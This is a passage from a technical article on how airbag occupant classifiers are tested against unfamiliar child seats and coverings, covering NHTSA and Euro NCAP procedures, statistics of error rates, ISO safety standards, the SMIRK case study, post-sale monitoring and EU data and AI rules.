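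NHTSA argues that the test is still useful because a system that fails with a loose belt would probably also fail with a tight one. This is right, but it only shows that a failure is informative. A system that passes with a belt tension of 134 newtons may still fail at 240, and parents need to know if it does.

The agency also matches dummies to child restraints. It won't put the 12-month-old dummy in a seat whose manual requires a heavier child, so the test doesn't cover babies whose parents have moved them into a bigger seat too early.

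### What earns points from Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP's *Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026), version 1.2 of which appeared in July, awards up to ten points for classifying the people in front.

| Feature | Condition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic airbag status | The car sets the airbag ON or OFF itself | 4 |
| Advice to the driver | The car detects a wrong status and prompts the driver to change it | 3 with a menu setting, 2 with a physical switch |
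| Manual switch only | The driver decides | 1 |
| Head near the dashboard | Warning when an adult's head is within 20 cm | 1 |
| Feet on the dashboard | Warning for feet in the middle and on either side | 1 |
| Size of adults | Restraints adapt to at least two sizes of occupant | 3 for the driver, 1 for the passenger |

Since at least 2016, Euro NCAP has required automatic systems to switch the airbag OFF for any rear-facing restraint and ON for a 5th-percentile adult or anyone larger (*Assessment of Automatic Passenger Airbag Disabling Systems*, 2016). For everyone in between, including children in forward-facing seats, the manufacturer chooses whether the airbag is on or off.

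The status indicator may take up to ten seconds to react when the occupant changes. Nissan's reprogrammed software, which needed 12 to 13 seconds at a standstill, would have been too slow.

Euro NCAP also requires an ON light, which is optional in the United States. It has to stay lit for 60 seconds after the car starts, so a parent who has just strapped in an infant carrier has time to notice that the airbag is ON.

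Euro NCAP gives manufacturers only a small incentive to install automatic classification. Its rating has four stages, each scored out of 100, and airbag status is worth four points in the Safe Driving stage. A manufacturer that replaces the whole system with a manual switch loses three of those four points.

### Two rear-facing seats in eight installations

Euro NCAP's technical bulletin SD 101, *Automatic Passenger Airbag Disabling* (2025), sets out the test matrix for airbag status. It specifies eight ways of installing named restraints, with child occupants ranging from a newborn to a ten-year-old. The procedure does not require real children, but it does call for adult human subjects, namely a small woman, an average man and a large man.

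Two of the products face backward. The Maxi-Cosi Pebble 360 is installed once with the belt and once on its own base, and the BeSafe Stretch is a larger seat for children up to about six. Euro NCAP's rule covers any rear-facing restraint, but the laboratory checks it with only these two.

For forward-facing seats and boosters, the manufacturer may set the airbag ON if it can show that the child is at no higher risk with the airbag than without it. The laboratory then checks the car against the manufacturer's own strategy. This allows good engineering, such as a gentler airbag, but two cars with full points can set the airbag differently for the same four-year-old.

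### People in normal clothing

The checks for a head or feet near the airbag use real people, who are clearly better than dummies for testing cameras, radar and electrical sensors. The system has to work for adults of all sizes in a realistic range of seat positions. It doesn't yet have to work for children, though Euro NCAP may add more cases in 2029.

A car can earn the points with a warning alone. It may take 30 seconds to give the warning and, if the passenger ignores it, may wait up to 15 minutes before repeating it. In the meantime, the airbag can still fire at the passenger's head or legs. Manufacturers may also let the driver turn the function off. Adapting the restraints to the passenger's posture also earns the points and would protect the passenger better, but it is harder to do.

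Euro NCAP states that the participants will wear normal clothing and that it will avoid "unrealistic and complex edge cases". Leaving out unrealistic cases is fair, but some complex cases are ordinary, such as a woman in a thick coat with a bag on her lap who bends down to look for her phone.

### What manufacturers have to explain

Classifying adults by size earns points partly through documents. Euro NCAP's *Occupant Stature Classification Dossier Guidance* (2026), also known as bulletin SD 103, describes the dossier that a manufacturer submits at least two months before testing. It should include:

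- the range of people in the data used for development, with curves that show where the small, average and large reference dummies fall
- each sensor, its position, and how the software combines several sensors
- the classes, and how the system assigns them
- what the system does when it can't classify the occupant, and when it switches to its default setting

If the system uses a camera, the manufacturer should also show that its data covers physical attributes that may affect detection, such as skin complexion.

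The dossier also has to cover classification errors. For example, the manufacturer has to show that if the system mistakes a small woman for an average man and adjusts the belt and airbag accordingly, the error doesn't push the predicted injuries to her head, neck, chest or abdomen into the worst category. The same applies if the system can't classify the occupant and uses its default.

This comes closer than anything else in either program to testing what happens when a classifier is wrong or unsure. However, the guidance deals only with adjusting the restraints to adults of different sizes, and considers only confusion between neighboring sizes. It does not address a child restraint that the system mistakes for an adult. The data it covers describes people, not objects, blankets or new child seats. Because the dossier rests on the manufacturer's own data, an outsider can more easily judge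 whether the explanation makes sense than whether the system behaves as described.

### How Euro NCAP varies its braking tests

Euro NCAP has gone further with systems that prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain why in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. Cars that did well in the standard tests sometimes did much worse after small changes, such as a parked car beside the road, a few traffic cones, or an object partly hiding a pedestrian. Manufacturers had been able to tune their systems to the published test points.

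The program widened its tests for 2026. One scenario, in which the car ahead brakes, used to have four test cases, with only one combination of speeds and one point of impact. It now has 11 combinations of speeds and seven points of impact. Roughly 80 percent of the score for the main types of collision comes from a standard range of conditions, 10 percent from a more demanding range, and 10 percent from "robustness layers" that add further variation.

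Some layers change how the other road user moves, or have the test car driven normally instead of steered by a robot. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform. For each scenario, Euro NCAP picks one layer at random and checks the prediction on the track. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer.

Other layers cover conditions that affect what the sensors can detect, such as rain, fog, darkness, low sun, clutter, and pedestrians' clothing. These are the closest equivalent to unfamiliar inputs in a cabin. Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own data for these layers, although it can ask for a track test in some cases. So even in the most advanced part of the program, outsiders seldom test perception under unusual conditions.

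The rules for airbag status have no robustness layers. The restraints and the ways of installing them are known in advance, and the laboratory doesn't vary the light, the blanket or the belt tension at random.

### For and against a fixed test

A fixed test gives every car the same task, so if one car passes and another fails, the difference lies in the cars rather than in how hard a laboratory made the test. A second laboratory can repeat the test, and the manufacturer can run it before production starts, which matters because a failure can lead to a recall of hundreds of thousands of cars. If the manufacturer and the laboratory disagree about the test conditions, they can end up disputing the result, as happened with the Nissan Sentra, when Nissan said that the laboratory had overtightened the belt.

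Fixed tests have also pushed every manufacturer to improve, because none can ignore a blanket or a seat-edge position once it is in the procedure. The Alliance credits the old list of restraints with shaping designs that reduced injuries to children and small adults, though much of that decline came from moving children to the back seat.

The objection to a published list is that manufacturers know exactly which cases their systems have to handle. This matters even if no one cheats. An engineering team with a deadline will spend its time on the cases that decide whether the car can go on sale, and a neural network trained on many images of 20 listed seats will be best at recognizing those 20. Palao and colleagues conclude that fixed-point testing is no longer enough for crash avoidance, and they expect systems with more AI to make the problem worse. Their reasoning applies at least as well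 to occupant classifiers.

In 1998 NHTSA proposed a much more open test, in which a suppression system should work with any restraint made for sale in the United States between two and ten years before the car model went on sale. Manufacturers could not have tuned their systems to a short list, but they would have faced hundreds of possible products, some almost impossible to find. The agency switched to a list the following year.

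Choosing test conditions at random from a known range would keep much of the fairness. A laboratory could publish limits for belt tension, light and covering, then draw the restraint and the conditions for each test by lot. Every manufacturer would know the range, but not which combination would be drawn. NHTSA puts the price of a complete set of the restraints on its new list at $4,322, and a suppression test doesn't damage them, so cost would not be the obstacle. It would be harder to decide what to do about a single failure in a rare combination, which may be bad luck for one car and a serious defect in another.

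### What a perfect score shows

In 2026 the supplier Aptiv reported that its camera-only system was right in 100 percent of regulatory cases and in over 99 percent of "due care" scenarios. In the industry, due-care tests are usually those that go beyond the official procedure. The phrase comes from the law. For certain older cars, NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* excuses a manufacturer that did not know, "in the exercise of due care", that a car failed to conform.

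The 100 percent figure means the system does what the law requires. The other figure is lower, but it is more informative about everyday use because it comes from a wider range of situations. An accuracy of 99.5 percent, for example, would mean one error in 200 scenarios.

How much a perfect score proves depends on the number of trials. If a system has a true error rate *p*, the probability that it makes no error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

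(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n*.

| Independent trials without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The trials have to be independent. Installing the same infant seat 300 times in the same car is closer to one trial than to 300, because the sensor will probably repeat any mistake it makes about that seat. The sample size for judging how a car handles other models of restraint is therefore the number of models tested. Even if NHTSA had drawn its 20 restraints at random from the market, a car that passed with all of them could still fail with up to 14 percent of models. With Euro NCAP's two rear-facing seats, the limit is 78 percent.

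NHTSA deliberately included difficult child seats in the US list, so passing with those is stronger evidence that a system will handle unlisted seats than passing with average ones would be. However, manufacturers know the list and can tune their systems to it, which makes success with the listed models weaker evidence about the rest.

At five minutes each, 300,000 physical trials would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A supplier can shorten this by recording sensor data once and replaying it through each new version of the software. But the replayed data includes no new people, seats or cabins, and a new camera position or seat design may make it useless.

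An error rate of 1 in 100,000 may be stricter than necessary, since an error endangers an infant only if it coincides with a crash. Suppose one trip in 200,000 ends in a crash severe enough to fire the airbag, and parents make ten million trips a year with an infant in front. An error rate of 1 percent would then put an infant in front of a firing airbag about once every two years, and a rate of 14 percent about seven times a year. Evidence from 300 well-chosen trials would be useful, though it would not come close to proving near-perfection.

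Running more trials does not show how a system handles situations that the testers never sampled. Suppose tests show that a system's error rate is below 1 in 100,000 on ordinary trips, but one trip in 1,000 falls outside the tested range, and the system gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then about 1 in 2,000, some 50 times that limit. Nearly all of the errors come from the untested trips, and another 300,000 ordinary trials would reveal none of these.

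## How safety standards for car perception handle unfamiliar inputs

Official tests check a finished car, while safety standards describe how the manufacturer should look for dangers during development and after the car is sold, including dangers that no official test covers. Following these standards is largely voluntary. The best known is ISO 26262, which a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration calls the industry's voluntary functional safety standard.

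The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for hazards with different causes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as the cracked capacitors in Honda's seat sensors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. Engineers call this field SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". A circumstance that makes the system behave dangerously, like a blanket over an infant carrier, is called a triggering condition.

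### What each standard covers

| Document | Current edition | Subject | Inputs unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Mostly outside its subject, since nothing has malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards without a malfunction | Possible triggering conditions, known or unknown |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Developers define the range of inputs and report where the system falls short |
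| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Safety cases for products without human supervision | The argument for safety has to hold throughout the stated environment |

According to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the third edition of ISO 26262 is due in 2027 at the earliest and is expected to tailor Part 6, on software, to machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* has reached the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, was planned to reach that stage on 14 October 2026.

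ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the two older standards to AI but leaves hazard analysis to them. It offers principles that each manufacturer uses to build a safety argument for its own system. It sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, because the uses of AI in cars are too varied and the technology changes too fast.

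Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to define the range of inputs that the system must handle. If the system meets its safety requirements in only part of that range, they have to report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the car. A covered infant carrier is within the range for an occupant classifier, so developers should add the missing examples to the training data. A washing machine may lie outside the range, but the car still needs an airbag status when one is on the seat.

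According to ISO, ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on situational awareness from sensors and algorithms, especially in emergency intervention and automated driving. An occupant classifier fits this general description, but safety standards for car perception were written mainly with other kinds of systems in mind, and most published examples concern roads.

UL 4600 is less directly relevant because it covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents it as a supplement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which are not enough for highly automated cars. A manufacturer of ordinary cars can still use its central idea, the safety case, which is a structured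 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behavior in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An uncovered carrier that the system labels correctly in tests | A tightly belted carrier that a weight sensor has mistaken for an adult in tests |
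| Unknown | A cello that nobody has tried, which the system would label as a child | A new infant seat that nobody has tried, which the system would label as an adult |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which engineers specify the system, look for hazards and their triggering conditions, and change the design wherever the system's response is unacceptable. They then verify the system in the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones during validation.

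Suppose validation includes a new infant seat with a rounded base, and the airbag turns ON. The situation is now known but still hazardous. The engineers retrain the classifier or add a sensor, and if the airbag then stays OFF, the situation becomes known and harmless. Finally, they estimate how likely a car is to encounter a hazardous situation they have not found, and release the system if the remaining risk is small enough.

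Drivers sometimes discover hazards that validation missed. For example, getting into a Nissan in an unusual way was an unknown hazardous situation until owners' complaints drew attention to it.

Testing reduces the number of unknown hazardous situations only if it covers situations that were not already known. Each new child seat on the market can create more unknown hazardous situations, even if the car stays the same.

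### Rating an active airbag in front of an infant

ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate a hazard, such as an active airbag in front of a rear-facing infant seat, in a given driving situation on three scales: severity (up to S3), exposure (up to E4) and controllability (up to C3, for "difficult or impossible to control").

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers can add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and lower sums require only ordinary quality management. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), every hazardous event rated A or higher gets a safety goal, from which engineers derive all further safety requirements.

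Carmakers rarely publish these ratings, and there seems to be no public one for this hazard, so the following rating is only an illustration. Severity is clearly S3, because the bag can kill the infant. Controllability is C3, because a baby can't move away and the driver has no time to act once the crash begins. A manufacturer might argue that the driver could notice the dark OFF lamp before the crash, but no field study shows that drivers reliably do.

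Exposure is harder to settle. Suppose 2 percent of trips carry an infant and 8 percent of those infants ride in front. The situation then occurs on 0.16 percent of trips, well below the 1 percent of driving time that the standard gives as a guideline for E2. Other ways of counting lead to other levels:

| What counts as exposure | Rating | Sum with S3 and C3 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash while an infant rides in front | E1 | 7 | A |
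| An infant riding in front, averaged over all cars | E2 | 8 | B |
| An infant riding in front on nearly every trip, as in some families | E4 | 10 | D |

ASIL B seems the most defensible rating. Counting only the moments of a crash as exposure would lower the rating of almost any airbag function, and the standard warns against describing situations so narrowly that the rating drops inappropriately. A family that always drives with its baby in front faces more risk, but exposure normally refers to how people in general use the car.

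Engineers disagree about similar ratings. *State-of-the-art for Child Presence Detection* (Watts, 2025), a mailing list post from the supplier Bosch, discusses systems that detect children left in parked cars. Watts had found no public hazard analysis that he considered state of the art. Severity seemed indisputable to him, with roughly 20 to 50 deaths a year in the United States, but he had seen conflicting arguments about exposure and controllability.

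The level determines how carefully engineers must guard against malfunctions. For ASIL B, ISO 26262 recommends that random hardware failures violate the safety goal less than once in ten million hours. With half-hour trips, that is less than one trip in 20 million. The target covers only random hardware failures, so a sensor could meet it even if the classifier mislabeled every covered carrier.

ISO 21448 includes a section on acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, but the manufacturer has to choose the value (ISO, 2022). According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk.

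### From the hazard to a release criterion

Euro NCAP's rule that the airbag must be OFF for any rear-facing restraint would serve as the safety goal. The rule covers restraints that don't exist yet, so testing a list of products can't show that a car meets it.

Next, the engineers list triggering conditions for each sensor, such as a tight belt for a weight sensor, a blanket for a camera and a wet cushion for an electrical sensor. The list must also include cases where the passenger changes but the system keeps the old classification.

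These conditions determine what data the developers need. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a camera that has to detect British stop signs and sorts the data requirements by four criteria. These criteria have close equivalents in a car's cabin.

| Criterion | Hawkins's road signs | Equivalent for infant seats |
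|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Only signs found on British roads | Restraints from the countries where the car is on sale, recorded with its own type of sensor |
| Accuracy | The labeled box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The label is "rear-facing restraint" even if a blanket hides the seat |
| Balance | As many examples of each sign | Many rear-facing restraints, although they are rare in front seats |
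| Completeness | Every viable combination of weather, light, damage and obstruction | Every viable combination of restraint, covering, belt tension and light |

Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins's list of conditions allows 1,728 combinations, which makes 74,304 cases across 43 types of sign. That is more than the roughly 52,000 images in the data set, although some combinations may not be viable. The example uses synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images showing heavy rain. Engineers could add blankets to cabin images in the same way, but they can only add what they have thought of.

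For everything else, the car needs a runtime monitor, which checks each classification while the car is in use. In Hawkins's example, software can reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the system into a safe state. That check wouldn't reject a sharp image of an unfamiliar object, so a cabin monitor would also need an out-of-distribution detector, a comparison with a second sensor and a limit on how long a stored class remains valid. If any of these checks failed, the airbag would stay OFF until the system had good evidence of an adult.

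The release criterion turns a tolerable amount of harm into an error rate. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles and arrives at a requirement to detect a sign in 95 percent of images taken within 80 meters of it. For the airbag, the expected number of deployments in front of infants over the life of a fleet is

*N* × *T* × *f* × *c* × *e*

where *N* is the number of cars, *T* the trips each one makes, *f* the share of trips with a rear-facing seat in front, *c* the chance that a trip ends in a crash that fires airbags, and *e* the share of trips with such a seat on which the airbag is wrongly ON.

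If *f* is 0.16 percent and *c* is one in 200,000, a million cars that each make 700 trips a year for 15 years would have about 84 such crashes with an infant seat in front. If the manufacturer accepts an expected 0.1 deployments over those 15 years, *e* can be at most 0.12 percent. Proving that would take about 2,500 independent trials without an error, by the calculation in the previous section.

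Unfamiliar inputs could easily use up this allowance. Suppose 1 percent of trips with an infant seat involve something unfamiliar, and the classifier turns the airbag ON in half of them. Those trips alone would produce an error rate of 0.5 percent. To stay within the allowance, the monitor would have to catch about three-quarters of these errors, even if the classifier never failed on a familiar seat. On the SVIRO-Uncertainty test, the attractor autoencoder caught about one error in nine.

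### SMIRK, a complete public example

Manufacturers keep their safety cases confidential, which makes it hard to judge whether the process works. Borg and colleagues therefore built a demonstration system, SMIRK, and published its code, data and the whole safety case for its learned component. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator.

When a car's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder redraws the part of the image around the detection, and the system rejects the detection if the redrawn version differs too much from the original. Before the car brakes, software then applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians don't float above the ground.

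The hazard analysis found two dangers: missing a pedestrian and braking for something harmless. The researchers rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking as barely controllable. The autoencoder guards against the latter.

The team deliberately limited SMIRK to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator supplied eight human figures, and five simple shapes served as unfamiliar objects. No figure or shape appeared in more than one of the training, internal testing and final verification sets. Engineers who hadn't helped develop the network carried out the verification.

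| Verification result | Limit | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK would have exceeded its limit for false detections without the autoencoder. Adding the autoencoder let it reject every cube and pyramid, but also made it miss almost 18 times as many nearby pedestrians, which was still within the limit for missed pedestrians.

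Across all distances, the autoencoder caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them were in images of the only adult man in the verification set, a construction worker. The men in the training set wore casual or business clothes. His work clothes probably made him look unfamiliar, although the researchers do not examine the cause.

Similarly, a detector trained on car passengers in everyday clothes might reject an adult in a high-visibility jacket, and the airbag would stay OFF. An average over all adults could hide this, so a cabin safety case should report rejections separately for different groups and kinds of clothing, as SMIRK's does for men, women and children.

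Some of SMIRK's design choices are less suited to a cabin. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly from then on. In a cabin, that rule would leave a passenger who held up a coat for a second without an airbag for the whole trip. SMIRK's autoencoder was also unreliable for objects closer than 10 meters, probably because the training data had few close-up images, so the researchers switched it off at that range. A cabin system can't exclude difficult cases this way, because it must set an airbag status even at night or with a blanket on the seat.

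The two systems also differ in what happens after a rejection. A driver can still brake if SMIRK rejects a pedestrian, but when a classifier rejects an adult, the passenger has no comparable way to make up for the missing airbag in a crash.

In simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a simple shape. These results show that the parts work together, but a cube on an empty road is much easier to detect as unfamiliar than a covered infant carrier among coats and bags. The most useful lesson may be how much effort the process takes, since even this very limited system needed 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence under the method the team used, which came from researchers at the University of York.

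### Can anyone count what nobody has thought of?

ISO 21448 asks manufacturers to estimate how likely a car is to meet an unknown hazardous situation. A critic can object that this is impossible because nobody can list an unknown condition, test it or assign it a probability. On this view, a manufacturer that reports a small remaining risk has measured only the conditions it knew about. Willers and others, cited by Borg and colleagues, similarly argue that accuracy figures cannot establish safety, and that it remains an open question when a safety case has covered a concern well enough.

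One reply is that a rate can be estimated without a list. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. If *N* observations include *n*₁ kinds of thing that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about

*n*₁ / *N*

If engineers record 100,000 trips, sort everything unusual on the seat into kinds, and find 40 kinds that appear only once, about one future trip in 2,500 will include a kind they haven't recorded. With crashes at one trip in 200,000, a new kind would coincide with a crash on one trip in 500 million, or at most 1.4 times a year in the fleet of a million cars. This assumes new kinds are no more common on trips that end in crashes than on other trips. Only some of these crashes would involve an infant, so the danger would be smaller than this figure suggests.

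Engineers can also estimate how many conditions they have overlooked by comparing independent lists. If one team lists 30 triggering conditions, another lists 24, and 18 are on both, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four are missing. SMIRK's developers used this kind of estimate, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many problems their requirements documents contained. The estimate tends to be too low, because a condition that is hard for one team to imagine is usually hard for the other too.

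Staged release offers evidence from real use. A manufacturer could first install a new classifier in 5,000 cars and wait a month. At two trips a day, those cars would make 300,000 trips, but with infants in front on 0.16 percent of trips, only 480 would be relevant. If the same families drive with a baby in front every day, those 480 trips come from about eight families with eight infant seats. Even a perfect record would be compatible with the system failing on 31 percent of infant seats.

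A staged release is much better at catching the opposite error, where the system turns the airbag off for an adult, because thousands of adults would sit in those cars. Some would notice the OFF lamp and complain.

Field data is also less likely to reveal errors in occupant classification than in automatic braking. If the braking system misses a pedestrian, the driver usually brakes, and the car can record the disagreement, but labeling an infant carrier as an adult has no effect unless the car crashes. Engineers therefore need another way to find the correct answer, such as adding a second sensor, asking the driver or having a person review the image.

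These methods can estimate an upper limit on how often unknown conditions occur, though they don't reveal what those conditions are. The manufacturer needs this limit to decide whether to release the car. The limit holds only while future trips resemble the recorded ones, so the manufacturer has to keep measuring after the car goes on sale.

### Monitoring and updates after the sale

The clause on operation in ISO/PAS 8800 covers collecting field data, evaluating the risks found in it, and retraining and reapproving the AI. It also provides for a periodic review of the whole safety argument.

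To help track the infant seat hazard, a car could count how often the monitor rejects a classification, how often two sensors disagree and how often the airbag status changes during a trip. None of these counts requires knowing who was on the seat. If rejections rose from 5 to 6 percent of trips over a few months, a popular new child seat might be the reason. But an infant carrier that the classifier confidently labels as an adult would not add to the rejection count, so the manufacturer should also buy and test new restraints as they come out.

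Software updates can fix a classifier quickly. Aptiv's *Q&A* promotes its camera-only classifier as ready for future rules that require finer distinctions between occupants, and the company offers upgrades over the air. But an update that lowers the overall failure rate can still introduce new failures. Suppose the old version fails on 10 of 1,000 restraints and the new one fails on 8, but only 3 restraints fail with both. Five restraints that used to work now fail, and parents who checked the lamp when they bought the restraint may never check it again. A manufacturer should therefore compare the versions restraint by restraint before it sends out an update.

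In Europe, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates. Before each update, they must assess whether it affects an approved system, and if it does, they may need to have the approval extended. In the United States, an update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall.

### What may leave the cabin

Counts can show that something unfamiliar is becoming more common, but an engineer usually needs the image to find out what it is. An image of a recognizable passenger is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The manufacturer needs a legal basis for collecting it, may collect only what the purpose requires and can't keep it indefinitely. The most useful images for this hazard show babies, and the buyer's consent doesn't automatically cover a passenger.

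The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles recommend processing personal data inside the vehicle where possible. EU rules for driver-attention warnings are stricter and forbid passing the data to third parties and require its deletion right after processing. If the same camera covers the driver and the passenger, the manufacturer has to keep the two uses separate.

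A manufacturer could send only radar or depth data, from which people are harder to identify, or blur faces before an image leaves the car. Blurring would preserve the shape of a covered carrier, though it might remove details that caused the classifier's error. The manufacturer could also pay volunteers to drive monitored cars. Their passengers can give informed consent, and parents can consent for their children, but volunteers who know a camera is recording may install child seats more carefully than other parents.

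### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover and that a third party must assess. A learned classifier that controls an airbag fits this definition, but almost none of the Act's requirements apply to it directly. Article 2(2) makes this exception for high-risk systems in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's vehicle approval laws.

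The Act's high-risk requirements can also affect cars indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts certain new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Under the requirements, data sets must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. Such a rule for occupant classifiers could turn data requirements like Hawkins's from good practice into a condition for selling a car in Europe.
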